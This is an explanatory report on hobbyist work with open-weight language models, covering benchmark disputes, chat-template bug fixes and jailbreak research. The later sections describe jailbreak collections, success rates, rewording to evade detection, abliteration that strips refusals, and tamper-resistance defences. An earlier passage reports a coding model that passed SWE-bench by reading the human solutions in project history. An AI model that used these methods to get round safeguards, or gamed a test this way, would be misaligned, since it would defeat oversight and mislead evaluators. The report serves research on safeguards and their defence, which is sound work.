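Keyword matching ranked the translation method first of the eight, and the language model ranked it last. The rankings differed because Vicuna often just translated the request back into English, without refusing or helping. The researchers found this in 31 of the 50 Vicuna responses they read.

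Keyword matching can also miss successes. For one of the other jailbreaks on Vicuna, it gave a success rate of 40%, compared with the language model's 44%, perhaps because a response can include a refusal phrase and then answer anyway. The classifier was more lenient than the language model on the translation method, giving it a much higher success rate, but stricter on the fiction method, which it scored at zero.

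The language model's verdicts may be unreliable, because Nguyen and colleagues had not checked its accuracy for this task and the same model had helped to steer some of the attacks. They inspected the results of the repeated requests by hand and estimated a success rate of about 42%, fairly close to the language model's 50%. But they call this an informal observation that depended on one author's subjective judgement.

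The wording of an answer can sway an automated judge as well. In a supplementary experiment, the three smaller models rated the general quality of answers from 1 to 10. Qwen3's average rating fell from 8.4 to 6.5 when the answers had a fearful tone, although the information was supposed to be the same. Adding an invented quotation lowered Qwen3's average from 7.8 to 5.5 but barely changed Llama 2's. When the researchers inserted errors into an answer's reasoning, Qwen3's rating dropped by four and a half points and Llama 2's by only about one. These ratings measured quality, not harm, so they can't give us an error rate for counts of refusals, but they are a good reason to read some of the answers before trusting a score.

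The number of attempts matters as much as the judge. On Vicuna, a method that repeatedly rewrote the request succeeded 64% of the time with up to 25 responses to each request, while the fiction method succeeded 32% of the time with one response. The researchers then let both methods produce up to five. The fiction method rose to 66% and the rewriting method fell to 16%. (They had also reduced the number of separate searches that the rewriting method could make, so the change in the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.)

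If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With a 1% chance each time, 90 attempts give a 60% chance of at least one success. When Llama 2 received each of the original requests only once, none of the three judging methods recorded a success. So a hobbyist who reports that a model refuses after trying once may be as misleading as one who tries a hundred times and posts the only success without mentioning the 99 failures.

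Nguyen and colleagues tested small models, two of them from 2023, and didn't repeat the whole experiment to see how much the results varied. Their exact percentages probably won't hold for newer models. But different methods of judging gave such different results that a compliance rate means little unless its author explains how they counted successes and how many attempts they allowed.

### Leaked answers and favourable selections

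A model can also score well because it has seen the answers, often because its training data included the test questions and their solutions. IQuest-Coder-V1 had a different problem, which users found within about two days of its release.

IQuestLab had announced that its 40-billion-parameter model scored 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that each require a model to fix a real fault in a software project. That score would have put it slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model at the time, which scored 80.9%. IQuestLab had also published records of what its model did during the test. People who read them saw that the model had searched the project's history and found later changes, including the human programmers' solutions. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* explains that careful testers delete this later history for that reason.

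According to aicybr's *IQuest-Coder-V1*, IQuestLab had used outdated test files that left the history exposed. IQuestLab repeated the test with the official files and published a corrected score of 76.2%, with 26 fewer tasks solved. The new score was still good but no longer beat the leading closed models. The users could find the fault because IQuestLab had published the records, which reflects rather well on the developer too.

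Selective reporting is harder to expose because the evidence of it is missing. If a fine-tuner makes ten versions of a model that each truly refuse 7% of requests, and tests each version on 100 prompts, there is a better than even chance that at least one will refuse three times or fewer. The fine-tuner can publish that version with an honest count, and readers will think it is better than it is. Retesting the chosen version on new prompts would correct most of the error, but nobody can make a hobbyist do that.

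### Reflection 70B

Users sometimes have to identify a model before they can judge how good it is. In early September 2024, Matt Shumer, head of the startup HyperWrite, announced Reflection 70B as "the world's top open-source model" and said he had fine-tuned it from Meta's Llama 3.1. VentureBeat's *New open source AI leader Reflection 70B's performance questioned, accused of fraud* (2024) describes how the claim lost credibility over a weekend.

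On 7 September, the testing company Artificial Analysis reported that the model had done no better on MMLU than the older Llama 3 and much worse than Llama 3.1. Shumer replied that something had gone wrong with the weights during the upload. This was plausible, since broken copies do make good models look bad. He then let Artificial Analysis test a version on a private server. That version did better but still fell short of the original claims, and Artificial Analysis pointed out that it couldn't verify which model it was testing.

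Reddit users cited a comparison of the weights that suggested Reflection came from Llama 3, not Llama 3.1. Others suspected that Shumer's private server was passing questions to Anthropic's Claude. On the model's Hugging Face page, gileneo wrote in *🚩 Report* that the benchmark results were not real. One user objected that the accusation relied on a faulty connection through the OpenRouter service. Another replied that OpenRouter had only forwarded requests to Shumer's server, and that the way the server divided text into tokens was one of the signs that it was using Claude.

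Shumer apologised on 10 September for getting ahead of himself. About a month after the launch, Sahil Chaudhary, whose company Glaive had supplied the training data, published a post-mortem along with the weights, data and code. He had found a bug in the evaluation code that inflated some scores. VentureBeat's *Reflection 70B saga continues as training data provider releases post-mortem report* (2024) lists a new score of 70.8% on one mathematics test, down from 79.7%, although two other scores rose slightly. Shumer conceded that the model hadn't reached the benchmark scores he first reported, according to The Decoder's *World's best open source model falls short of promised performance* (2024).

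Chaudhary denied that the server had ever used Claude. A member of r/LocalLLaMA replied that Chaudhary could have spent the month training a new model to imitate the suspicious behaviour. The release therefore couldn't prove what had been running on the server in September, but people could use it to check the performance claims themselves.

Hobbyists share the credit for this with a professional company, which made the most important measurement, and some of the accusations went further than the evidence. But a large, argumentative group examined the weights, the server and later the training data, and did much of this within days. A single tester probably wouldn't have done so much so quickly.

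Shumer had also invested in Glaive, which he disclosed only later, describing the stake as small. If the head of a company can leave that out of a widely publicised launch, an anonymous forum user can easily praise a model without mentioning that they made it. There seems to be no good estimate of how often this happens.

When Andrej Karpathy spoke in 2023 of trusting r/LocalLLaMA, he was praising the comments, where other users can object to a post, and not every score in a headline. Claims about refusals probably get less of this scrutiny than claims to have the world's best model. Fewer people have a reason to dispute them, and when the test questions are private, other users can check much less.

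## Which of their findings have led to repairs?

The Reddit users who examined Reflection 70B wanted to know whether a claim was true, and the most they could hope for was a correction. Getting a fault repaired is harder. The best-documented repairs from outside the developers are to a model's packaging, the files distributed with the weights that specify how other software should use them, and rarely to anything the model learned in training.

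### Gemma and Phi-4

Daniel Han and his brother Michael maintain Unsloth, a program that makes fine-tuning faster and less demanding of memory. In 2024 Daniel Han became known for finding eight bugs in Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models. Han (2024), in *Fixing bugs in Gemma, Llama & Phi-3*, describes one of them. Each layer of a model passes its numbers through a curve called an activation function. Gemma needed an approximate version of a curve known as GELU, but the code used the exact version:

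- Exact: x/2 × (1 + erf(x/√2))
- Approximate: x/2 × (1 + tanh(√(2/π) × (x + 0.044715x³)))

The exact and approximate curves differ by less than a thousandth at any point. The exact one was still wrong for Gemma, because the model's weights fitted the approximation and small mismatches can add up over many layers. Unsloth fixed this by restoring the approximation. Han reported an even smaller error in Microsoft's Phi-3, where a setting for how much text the model looks at was 2,047 tokens instead of 2,048.

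Microsoft put the weights of its next model, Phi-4, on Hugging Face in January 2025, and users soon complained of strange or plainly wrong answers. In a post on r/MachineLearning for Unsloth, Han said he had found and fixed four bugs, and explained how. When he ran the model, he noticed that the software opened a new turn for the assistant even when he had switched that option off. This led him to suspect the chat template, and he traced the problem to the configuration of the tokenizer, which turns text into tokens and back.

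He also found that the configuration named the wrong end marker. Phi-4 ends each of its turns with one special token, but the configuration specified a different one, so other software could leave the first as stray text after an answer. Many people could notice the problem, but identifying the cause took knowledge of tokenizers. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *Phi-4 Bug Fixes by Unsloth*, wrote that Han's explanation accounted for odd endings he had noticed in his own experiments a few days earlier.

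### How a model can fail to learn when to stop

Another of the Phi-4 bugs did its damage when people fine-tuned the model. The same token marked the end of a text and served as padding, which is filler that brings short training examples up to the length of long ones. In many training programs, this goes wrong as follows:

1. The program pads the short examples.
2. It hides the padding from the training process, because the model shouldn't learn to write filler.
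3. To do this, it hides every position that contains the padding token.
4. The real end marker is the same token, so the program hides that as well.
5. The model never gets any practice at stopping, and after fine-tuning it may run on indefinitely.

The write-up of Han's talk illustrates this with a made-up sequence. Suppose the last word of an answer is token 42, the end marker is token 2, and two tokens of padding follow. If padding is also token 2, the sequence is 42, 2, 2, 2, and the model learns only from the 42. If padding is instead token 0, the sequence is 42, 2, 0, 0, and the model learns from both the 42 and the end marker.

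Han repaired Phi-4 by using a spare token, one the model had never seen in training, as padding. He sent his fixes to Microsoft, which was still reviewing them when he published the post. He uploaded corrected copies to Hugging Face without waiting for the review, so some users got the repair before Microsoft had approved it. By 11 January, Willison was telling his readers about the corrected copies. People who had already downloaded the original still had to hear about the problem and replace their copy.

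It is harder to say how much the fixes improved the answers. Han cited tests by Reddit users and better scores on a public leaderboard, but a commenter elsewhere pointed out that a different upload of Phi-4 did much better on some of the same tests, including mathematics. Microsoft's own upload scored about 12% on the mathematics test, Han put his corrected copy at 20%, and Microsoft had reported 80.4%. The gap is so large that the leaderboard was probably rejecting correct answers because they were in the wrong format, as Han suspected, so its scores are poor evidence of whether the fixes helped. Anyone can confirm the bugs without those scores by opening the configuration file and looking for the wrong marker.

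### How far Unsloth is a hobbyist case

Unsloth began as the brothers' open-source project and has grown into a company with its own application and a large catalogue of quantized models. That makes the Gemma and Phi-4 cases weaker evidence about hobbyists. Han knew from earlier bug hunts where to look, and he could get Microsoft to review his fixes. An ordinary member of r/LocalLLaMA usually has neither advantage. Each bug announcement also sends people to Unsloth's corrected copies, which gives the company a reason most hobbyists lack to do the dull work of diagnosis, but also a reason to make its own versions look good.

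Less prominent people make similar repairs. In *google-gemma-3-27b-it-qat-q4_0-gguf-small*, stduhpf offered a smaller copy of a quantized model that Google had published, and corrected some control token information that had slightly worsened the model's answers. stduhpf credited one person with finding the fault, another with passing on the news, and a Reddit user with working out how to fix it. The copy was downloaded 5,319 times in a month, but people who kept using Google's file did not get the correction.

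A repair to a shared program can reach more people. When users fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3, they often gave it two start-of-text tokens instead of one, which made the resulting model less accurate. Han mentions that a community contributor added a warning about this to llama.cpp. Anyone who updates the program gets the warning, whichever copy of a model they run and whether or not its maker knows about the problem.

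### Gemma 4 changes without changing its name

Google released a fix for four bugs in Gemma 4's official chat template in the week of 10 June 2026, according to digifella's *Gemma 4 Chat Template Fix* (2026), a set of notes on a video from that date. The bugs weakened the model in long conversations and agent tasks, often without users noticing.

The Decoder's *Gemma 4 gets a stealth update that fixes tool calling bugs* describes a Google update to every size of the model that fixed faults in how it calls outside tools and made cut-off answers less common. On a test that simulates customer service for a telecoms company, the 31-billion-parameter model's score rose 10.1 percentage points to 62.7%. On a general test of tool calling, its score rose only 0.4 points.

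Neither account credits a user with the discovery, so hobbyists may or may not have prompted these repairs. Users did object that Google kept the name "Gemma 4" for the update instead of using something like "Gemma 4.1". Without a new number, testers can't tell from the name which files they have.

Users also disagreed about what the template should do. Gemma 4 can write out its reasoning before it answers, and the template controls how much of that reasoning the model sees later. Google made a change on 15 July to preserve more of it. In a Hugging Face proposal called *fix*, a contributor pointed out that the reasoning behind a tool call still disappeared when the user sent another message, and suggested changing one line. The software also had to reprocess about 27% of the conversation it had already stored.

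*Chat template may re-inject prior-turn reasoning during multi-turn tool use*, an automated message on the same model's page, asked for the opposite. Its author thought that feeding old reasoning back to the model could make it repeat itself endlessly. In a test, the model got stuck in 4 of 12 runs with the official template and in none after the author stopped the old reasoning from returning. This evidence is thin because the author tested a cut-down derivative of Gemma 4 rather than Google's model, and a difference of four runs could be due to chance.

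Neither discussion shows a reply from Google. Any developer would have had trouble satisfying both authors, because keeping the reasoning may help in one program and cause loops in another. Each author supplied a corrected template, so users could choose between them.

### The lossy conversion of Gemma 4

Users also reported that Gemma 4 deteriorated badly when they quantized it, and it took them some time to work out whether they were right. In *Very bad results with model quant and KV cache quant*, a Hugging Face discussion, a user described tests from 26 April 2026 that compared the 26-billion-parameter version's most likely next token before and after quantization. With both the weights and the model's working memory of the conversation at 8 bits, the tokens matched only 75.3% of the time.

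A second person couldn't reproduce this on a much smaller Gemma 4 model. They then compared two 8-bit copies of the 26-billion-parameter model, made from different 16-bit formats, and found enormous differences, especially when the working memory was also at 8 bits. After that test, they agreed that something was very wrong.

By then, the first user had noticed that merely switching the working memory from one 16-bit format to the other cut the agreement to 81.7%, so 8-bit compression was not the main cause. (Both formats take up the same space, but one covers a wider range of numbers and the other records them more precisely.) The test may also have had problems, because even the uncompressed model was extremely bad at predicting the test's Wikipedia text, which is strange for a good model. The first user asked Google to respond, but the discussion shows no reply. Two people had more or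 less confirmed an effect without establishing whether it came from Gemma's design, from llama.cpp or from the test.

On 5 June, Google's *Gemma 4 QAT models* announced versions designed to work well after compression. QAT stands for quantization-aware training, in which a developer simulates the rounding caused by compression so that the model learns to work with it. Google supplied some files ready for llama.cpp and unquantized ones for people to convert themselves.

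Unsloth's *Gemma 4 QAT* reports that the ordinary conversion wasted much of this effort. The 4-bit format stores a group of weights as small whole numbers that share a multiplier, called the scale. If training settled on a scale of 0.10, a weight of 0.30 can be stored exactly, as three times the scale. If the conversion program uses a scale of 0.11 instead, the nearest value it can store is 0.33. The program in llama.cpp did not have the scales that Google had used, and in Unsloth's comparison only about a quarter of the resulting bytes matched the intended ones. Unsloth wrote its own conversion method, which raised the match to 99.96%.

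This table shows how often the compressed model's top choice for the next token matched the uncompressed model's. E2B and E4B are small versions for phones and laptops.

| Gemma 4 version | Ordinary conversion | Unsloth's conversion |
|---|---|---|
| E2B | 89.3% | 98.2% |
| E4B | 90.9% | 98.5% |
| 12B | 74.1% | 88.8% |
| 26B | 70.2% | 85.6% |
| 31B | 87.9% | 96.7% |

Unsloth was measuring its own product, but its results have some outside support. One participant in a Hugging Face discussion among repackagers tested the E2B version and found that Unsloth's 4-bit copy was more accurate than an ordinary 8-bit one.

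Unsloth traced the loss to the conversion, so it wasn't an error in Google's model. The repackagers disagreed about whether it was an error at all. One had heard that the latest llama.cpp fixed it and planned to redo the affected files. Another replied that llama.cpp contained no such fix and that the loss "isn't a bug to begin with", because nobody had designed the program to handle models trained in this way. The second repackager had found that a common calibration step compensated for most of the problem. Google, llama.cpp's developers and the repackagers could each have improved the result, but none of them was clearly responsible for doing so.

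### Repackagers introduce faults of their own

The people who fix packaging errors also introduce new ones. In mid-August 2026, Alibaba released Qwen3.8-27B, and Unsloth published a compressed version for Nvidia chips the same afternoon. *Qwen3.8-27B-NVFP4 on a single DGX Spark* (2026), a post on Nvidia's developer forum, describes a user's discovery that the compressed version's tokenizer file contained a limit absent from Alibaba's original. The limit cut every prompt to 2,048 tokens, although the model could in principle read 262,144.

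The user first saw the fault with a large image, which takes up 2,280 tokens. Part of the image went missing, and the program stopped with an error. Text caused no error, and the model answered as though the rest of the prompt didn't exist. The user compared the file with the original, removed the limit from a copy and confirmed that a prompt of 7,573 tokens now arrived whole.

Unsloth's repackaged version of the previous model, Qwen3.6-27B, had the same fault with a limit of 16,384 tokens. The higher limit made it rarer and so harder to notice. Another forum member said this fault might explain the poor results that had made them give up on the model. Forum members urged the finder to report the fault on Unsloth's page, and the finder did, but the thread doesn't show whether or when Unsloth replaced the files.

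Even when the developer repairs a template correctly, as with Gemma 4, repackagers who copied the old one have to copy the new one too. Unsloth did this, according to an upload history that the security company Palo Alto Networks reproduces. In *Sync chat_template.jinja with upstream*, bmbrowning proposed the same update for another repackaged copy, then withdrew it because an earlier proposal for it was still waiting for approval.

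Other services can undo the work later. In *Ollama model registry provides wrong chat template*, a user described a Gemma 4 file that seemed to contain the full template, but people who fetched it through Hugging Face's connection to Ollama got a short generic one. The connection was probably at fault, in which case neither Google nor the repackager could have fixed the problem. Someone replying in another forum discussion, *Gemma 4 bug fixes and Research Request*, tried to sort out who should fix what, assigning the official template to Google and Hugging Face and the converted files to repackagers such as Unsloth. They treated faults in the programs that run the model, or that pass messages to and from it, as separate jobs.

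### The Qwen template

Volunteers also rewrite official templates and hope that the developer will adopt their changes. A contributor called froggeric maintains a popular alternative for Alibaba's Qwen models. In *Fixed jinja chat templates for Qwen 3.5, 3.6 & 3.8 (v22.1)* (eemin's copy), froggeric wrote that the official template released with Qwen 3.8 had "adopted our default reasoning preservation", meaning that the model would keep seeing its earlier reasoning unless a user chose otherwise.

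The dates are consistent with the claim, since froggeric restored this default on 2 July 2026, about six weeks before Qwen 3.8 appeared. But the claim rests on froggeric's word, and Alibaba's engineers could easily have reached the same decision on their own, because keeping the old reasoning lets software reuse work it has already done. An acknowledgement from Alibaba would settle the question, but froggeric doesn't cite one.

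froggeric also found new faults in the official template and published a revised version by 16 August. The model had a very high level of reasoning effort as its default, so on a hard task it could use up its allowance of tokens before it wrote any answer. The template also crashed when a program sent information about tools in a common format. A third complaint was that users could no longer turn reasoning off, which may have been a decision and not a mistake. froggeric's version comes with 34 automated checks, so other people can at least see whether it does what froggeric intended.

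### Security and privacy in the surrounding programs

Faults in the programs that run local models can harm users directly, and professionals tend to find the most serious ones. In May 2024, researchers at the security company Wiz reported a flaw in Ollama (CVE-2024-37032) that could let an attacker take over a server by getting it to fetch a malicious model. Ollama released a corrected version within days.

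Hobbyists find smaller problems of this kind in the course of their own work. point.free's *Quantizing Gemma 4's MTP drafters* is mostly about making a model faster on a laptop, but it also reports that llama.cpp's quantization program could record in its output file the full paths, on the maker's computer, to the calibration data and a file derived from it. Folder names often include a person's or client's name. The program had no option to prevent this during quantization, so a volunteer who published a model could reveal such details without knowing it. Anyone can confirm the leak by inspecting the file. A change to the program would protect new files, but those already in circulation would keep the information until their makers replaced them.

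### From a forum to a released model

Developers and researchers have also adopted improvements that hobbyists invented. The best example concerns how much text a model can handle. Meta's first LLaMA models were trained on at most 2,048 tokens at a time and failed on anything longer, which frustrated people who wanted long stories or conversations.

These models keep track of word order by rotating pairs of numbers. A token at position m gets a rotation of m × θ, where θ is a fixed angle that differs from pair to pair. Positions beyond 2,048 produce rotations that did not occur in training. In 2023 a hobbyist called kaiokendev proposed dividing every position by a constant s, so that the rotation becomes (m/s) × θ. If s is 4, the token at position 8,192 gets the rotation that position 2,048 had in training. All positions up to 8,192 then fall within the range used in training, and a little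 fine-tuning helps the model adjust to their closer spacing.

Members of r/LocalLLaMA soon improved on this. They got better results by stretching the slow rotations and leaving the fast ones, which separate neighbouring words, almost unchanged. A research paper later that year developed the idea into a method called YaRN. The member who had posted the earlier version on the forum co-wrote the paper.

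Three years later, people were using YaRN with Qwen3.8-27B. The user who found the 2,048-token fault also explained how to extend the model's limit from 262,144 tokens to 1,048,576, using a factor of 4. Alibaba advises people to turn YaRN on only when they need the length, because the stretching also applies to short texts. Nobody had to persuade a developer that it had made a mistake. The forum had published a method that was easy to try and that anyone could test, and researchers wanted the result as much as hobbyists did.

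### Reading the weights

People who have a model's weights can sometimes learn things about its training that the developer hasn't explained. Every token in a model's vocabulary has its own list of numbers, which hardly changes unless the token appears in training. Han averaged each token's numbers in the base version of Llama 3 and found some averages of zero, because Meta had reserved those tokens and never trained them. The chat template for the conversational version relies on some of these tokens, so using it to fine-tune the base version could ruin the result. Unsloth's software now gives the untrained tokens the average of the trained tokens' numbers. Han's simpler advice was to use the template only with the conversational version.

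The same kind of inspection can hint at what a developer trained on, since a strange token with well-developed numbers probably appeared in the training data. But unusual numbers are easier to find than to explain, as a dispute on Qwen's page for Qwen3.8-27B shows. A user said that eight parts of the model had the wrong scale and that this made it reason for too long. The evidence for overthinking was an answer about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away, in which the model used 137 tokens of reasoning before it recommended driving.

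Others replied that 137 tokens took two or three seconds, and that the question had fooled older models. The finder hadn't published the measurement method. One sceptic then posted a chatbot's opinion that the supposedly damaged parts didn't exist in those layers, and another participant counted the layers and showed that they did. Somebody else spent $300 on an AI model to reconstruct the method and concluded that the unusual scales were real.

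Even if they were, that wouldn't show that they caused the long reasoning. froggeric had blamed the high default effort for similar trouble, and another user ran the model at maximum effort for a day and found a set-up with no loops. A useful test would give the original and a corrected copy the same few hundred questions and compare the length of their reasoning and the quality of their answers. The finder promised benchmarks in the title, but the discussion contains no such comparison. Somebody published a "fixed" copy anyway, and the discussion shows no response from Alibaba. The finder thought only Alibaba could repair the model fully, by training it properly.

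### Which faults get repaired

In the successful cases, the finder wanted the model to work better, other people could reproduce the fault in minutes, and the repair meant replacing a small file or updating a program. The claim about damaged weights in Qwen met only the first of these conditions. The trouble with quantizing Gemma 4 was partly reproducible, but it had several possible causes and no one was clearly responsible for fixing it.

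Developers have played a smaller part in these repairs than the many-eyes argument would suggest. Outsiders often fixed the fault themselves and gave users a corrected copy, while the developer followed later or gave no public sign of having noticed. Google's corrections to Gemma 4 are the strongest example of a developer changing its own files, but nobody has shown that a hobbyist's report caused them. There may be more such cases than the public record suggests, because a company can fix a template after reading a complaint without announcing it.

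Nearly all of these repairs concern quality. The exceptions, fixes for the Ollama flaw and the leaked file locations, protect the person running the software, not people whom a model's answers might harm. Correcting a template could make refusals more reliable where the broken one had disrupted them, though none of the finders reported measuring this. The corrections also help people who want to misuse a model, since an uncensored version of Gemma 4 with the new template also becomes better at using tools.

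## Do their jailbreaks lead to stronger safeguards?

A developer can fix a chat template by replacing one small file, but to make a model refuse a jailbreak that used to work, the developer has to train it on many examples of the failure. A forum post usually supplies only one example, so a large collection of posts is more useful. Researchers have been making such collections since 2023.

### From forum posts to a standard test

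For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts from 14 sources across Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and public datasets, covering December 2022 to December 2023. According to the platforms' users, 1,405 of these were jailbreaks. The paper is named after the best-known family of jailbreaks, which asked ChatGPT to play a character who ignored OpenAI's rules.

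Of the 803 accounts that shared a jailbreak, 79% did so only once, while 28 kept refining theirs for more than 100 days. Most of the jailbreaks were aimed at hosted models. On FlowGPT, a website that asked users to name the target model, about 90% of jailbreaks were meant for GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at its launch.

Shen and colleagues then tested 55 of the jailbreaks on six models, three of them open-weight. They had GPT-4 generate 390 questions in areas that OpenAI's usage policy restricted, reviewed the questions by hand, and asked each one five times with each jailbreak. They counted an attempt as a success if the model actually answered the question.

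| Model | No jailbreak | Average jailbreak | Best jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 41% | 69% | 99.8% |
| GPT-4 | 44% | 69% | 99.9% |
| PaLM 2 | 53% | 56% | 91% |
| ChatGLM (open-weight) | 60% | 68% | 97% |
| Vicuna (open-weight) | 48% | 66% | 95% |
| Dolly (open-weight) | 86% | 87% | 94% |

The rates without a jailbreak are high partly because the questions included requests for legal advice and political campaign material, which the models often answered. GPT-3.5 answered 5% of questions about illegal activity without a jailbreak and 52% with an average one. Jailbreaks that people had written for ChatGPT also worked on most of the other models, so users who attacked a hosted chatbot were also finding weaknesses in open-weight models. Dolly rarely refused even without a jailbreak.

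The jailbreaks soon became much less effective on ChatGPT. When Shen and colleagues repeated the test on later versions of GPT-3.5, the average success rate was 67% for the June 2023 version and 10% for the November version. The November version refused even to add 1 and 1 if the request included a known jailbreak, which suggests that OpenAI had found a way to recognise the jailbreaks. Lightly rewording them raised the average success rate to between 27% and 39%, depending on the method.

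OpenAI didn't explain the change. Users' jailbreaks probably prompted it, but OpenAI hosts ChatGPT and could have found them in its own traffic rather than on forums. Some jailbreakers on Discord asked others to keep prompts off public platforms to avoid detection, and one family of jailbreaks took 142 days to spread from Discord to Reddit.

Shen and colleagues also reported their results to OpenAI, FlowGPT and the makers of the three open-weight models. By the time they submitted the paper, only LMSYS, which made Vicuna, had acknowledged the report, although they mention elsewhere that FlowGPT's security team was investigating. An amateur can't expect much more response than a research institute got for a systematic report.

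The collection has lasted longer than the jailbreaks in it. Other researchers turned it into a test called DoAnythingNow, and *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), includes it among the safety tests. Hobbyists' prompts have also helped automated attacks, some of which start from human-written jailbreaks and search for variants. Both red-teamers at AI companies and people who mean harm can use such attacks to find further weaknesses.

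### Turning jailbreaks into training data

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), a project by Ai2 and three universities, is the best-documented attempt to build a safeguard from users' jailbreaks. The researchers used two public collections of chatbot conversations rather than forums, and nobody had asked the users to attempt jailbreaks. From these conversations, they selected 16,850 prompts that got a harmful answer from a lightly safeguarded model. They identified 35 jailbreak tactics by hand in a sample of about 200 prompts, then used GPT-4 to look for these and new ones in the rest. Merging duplicates left about 5,700 distinct tactics.

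For comparison, they analysed 666 prompts from the collection by Shen and colleagues in the same way and found 510 tactics. This doesn't mean that forum users were less inventive, because 25 times as many prompts came from the conversations, and the average forum prompt combined slightly more tactics (6.6, against 6.3). Some of the chatbot users had presumably copied their jailbreaks from a forum.

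The project then used the tactics to make a training set called WildJailbreak, which contains about 262,000 requests with model answers. It had GPT-4 write direct harmful requests, disguised them with the tactics, and had GPT-3.5 write refusals. The set also contains harmless requests that look suspicious, paired with helpful answers. One asks how to eliminate the risk of bacteria when preparing raw sushi.

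To measure the effect, the researchers fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on several data mixtures. The basic mixture was the general training data for Ai2's Tulu 2 models. For the last three rows of this table, they removed the refusals from that data and added other safety data.

| Training data | Direct harmful requests that succeeded | Forum jailbreaks that succeeded | WildJailbreak attacks that succeeded | Harmless lookalikes refused |
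|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Tulu 2 data | 20.8% | 49.7% | 60.4% | 1.6% |
| Same data without refusals | 59.1% | 66.0% | 71.0% | 0.8% |
| With older public safety data | 66.0% | 27.3% | 67.7% | 0.4% |
| With WildJailbreak | 3.1% | 14.0% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| With only WildJailbreak's harmful requests | 5.7% | 36.7% | 0.2% | 54.4% |

Training on WildJailbreak made the model much safer without making it noticeably more likely to refuse harmless requests. Its general ability hardly changed. Its score on one test of instruction following fell from 75.9% to 74.6%, and its score on another rose. The 1.7% slightly overstates the improvement, because the attacks in that test came from the same process as the training data. The fall to 14.0% on forum jailbreaks is better evidence, since the researchers hadn't used those prompts to make WildJailbreak.

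The researchers had trained a model on older public safety data, which combined forum jailbreaks with two other datasets. The model resisted forum jailbreaks fairly well, but did no better than before on direct harmful requests and only slightly better on WildJailbreak's attacks. It may have learned to recognise particular prompts without learning what was wrong with them. The researchers instead suggest that the other two datasets were designed for comparing pairs of answers and made poor examples to imitate. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

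In the last row, the model trained only to refuse rejected more than half of the harmless requests that resembled jailbreaks. Roleplayers have particular reason to worry about this, because when Shen and colleagues compared jailbreaks with ordinary prompts, the closest matches were mostly prompts that asked ChatGPT to play a character in a game or story. A clumsy fix for jailbreaks could easily make a model refuse ordinary fiction, giving annoyed users another reason to look for an uncensored version.

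### What happened to WildJailbreak afterwards

Researchers still use WildJailbreak. *Olmo 3* includes it in its safety tests and scores answers with *WildGuard* (2024), a companion model that judges whether a request or answer is harmful. *ReSI* (October 2026), a proposal for repeatedly improving a model's safety, took its safety training data from WildJailbreak and tested the results on 2,000 WildJailbreak requests.

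The effect on a finished model is harder to trace, because later training can undo some of the benefit. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested 12 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 from different stages of training. On a set of harmful requests called SORRY-Bench, the model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time before it was trained to follow instructions. The rate fell to 3.0% after the first stage of that training, then rose to 3.9% in the finished conversational model. On a second test, it fell from 35.4% to 4.8%, then rose to 9.8%.

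In both tests, the rate rose during preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) found a similar loss of resistance to jailbreaks at this stage. It also found that Dolci, Ai2's data for the later training of Olmo 3, contained several examples that taught the model to comply with unsafe requests. A few bad examples can therefore undo part of the benefit of good safety data elsewhere in the training. These figures reflect Olmo's whole training, so they don't show how much any single dataset contributed.

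Many of the people whose jailbreaks went into this work never reported anything. Forum users supplied a test that researchers still use, and chatbot users unknowingly supplied most of the tactics behind WildJailbreak. Researchers could collect those tactics only because someone had recorded the chatbot users' conversations. A local model normally sends no record to anyone, so someone who jailbreaks one at home contributes to a dataset only by publishing the result.

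Academic researchers would probably have built safety datasets without the forums. They already had automated attacks, and *WildTeaming at Scale* compares its method with several. But those attacks tended to find variations on one trick, and sometimes couldn't find a second distinct one. Real users provided more varied tricks. On that evidence, users improved the training data and perhaps got it made sooner, but they weren't the reason people wanted it.

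### Defending against safeguard removal

In 2024, academic researchers published a finding about how models represent refusal, and hobbyists turned it into tools that remove safeguards automatically. These tools gave defence designers a new and specific attack to stop. Members of the US House of Representatives also attended a demonstration of the altered models in April 2026, according to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*.

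Some papers on defences now name the hobbyists' method, abliteration, in their titles. *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025) trained models to refuse at greater length, to make the refusals harder to remove. Abliteration lowered the refusal rates of ordinary models by 70 to 80 percentage points, in one case to 13.6%, while models with the defence still refused more than 90% of the time after abliteration. The defence lowered their scores on a general knowledge test by between 0.5% and 1.3%. Abliteration also left their writing less coherent than that of abliterated ordinary models, which helps the defender because an attacker ends up with a worse model.

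But a defence that stops one version of an attack may fail against the next. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *INSEP* that researchers had tested each earlier defence of this kind against at most one abliteration attack. The team, from the bank J.P. Morgan Chase, designed a defence that makes the signal these attacks target harder to find. They compared it with six others on eight models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, using five attacks, including a popular hobbyist tool.

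Brugere and colleagues also addressed a weakness in earlier scoring. If a test counts only harmful answers, a model that produces gibberish or evasive answers gets a perfect safety score. They therefore measured whether answers were coherent and direct, whether the model refused harmless requests, and how much knowledge it retained. On a combined score, their defence came first on average across the eight models.

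Hobbyists influenced INSEP more clearly than they influenced WildJailbreak. The researchers cite community tools to explain why the attack matters, and they use one to test the defence. But INSEP isn't meant to withstand fine-tuning on harmful examples, which Brugere and colleagues treat as a separate threat. Someone who finds the quick tool no longer works can switch to fine-tuning.

Defences against fine-tuning have a poor record. *Fool's Gold* (2026) reviews several that looked strong until other researchers attacked them. It concludes from this work that an attacker can defeat the whole class of tamper-resistance defences by adapting the fine-tuning and taking care to preserve the model's abilities. The paper proposes deceiving the attacker instead.

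### Tampering with 21 models

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), led by the University of Waterloo in Canada and the AI security research non-profit FAR.AI, is the broadest test so far. The researchers wanted a common test because each new defence had come with its own attacks and measurements, which made the claims impossible to compare.

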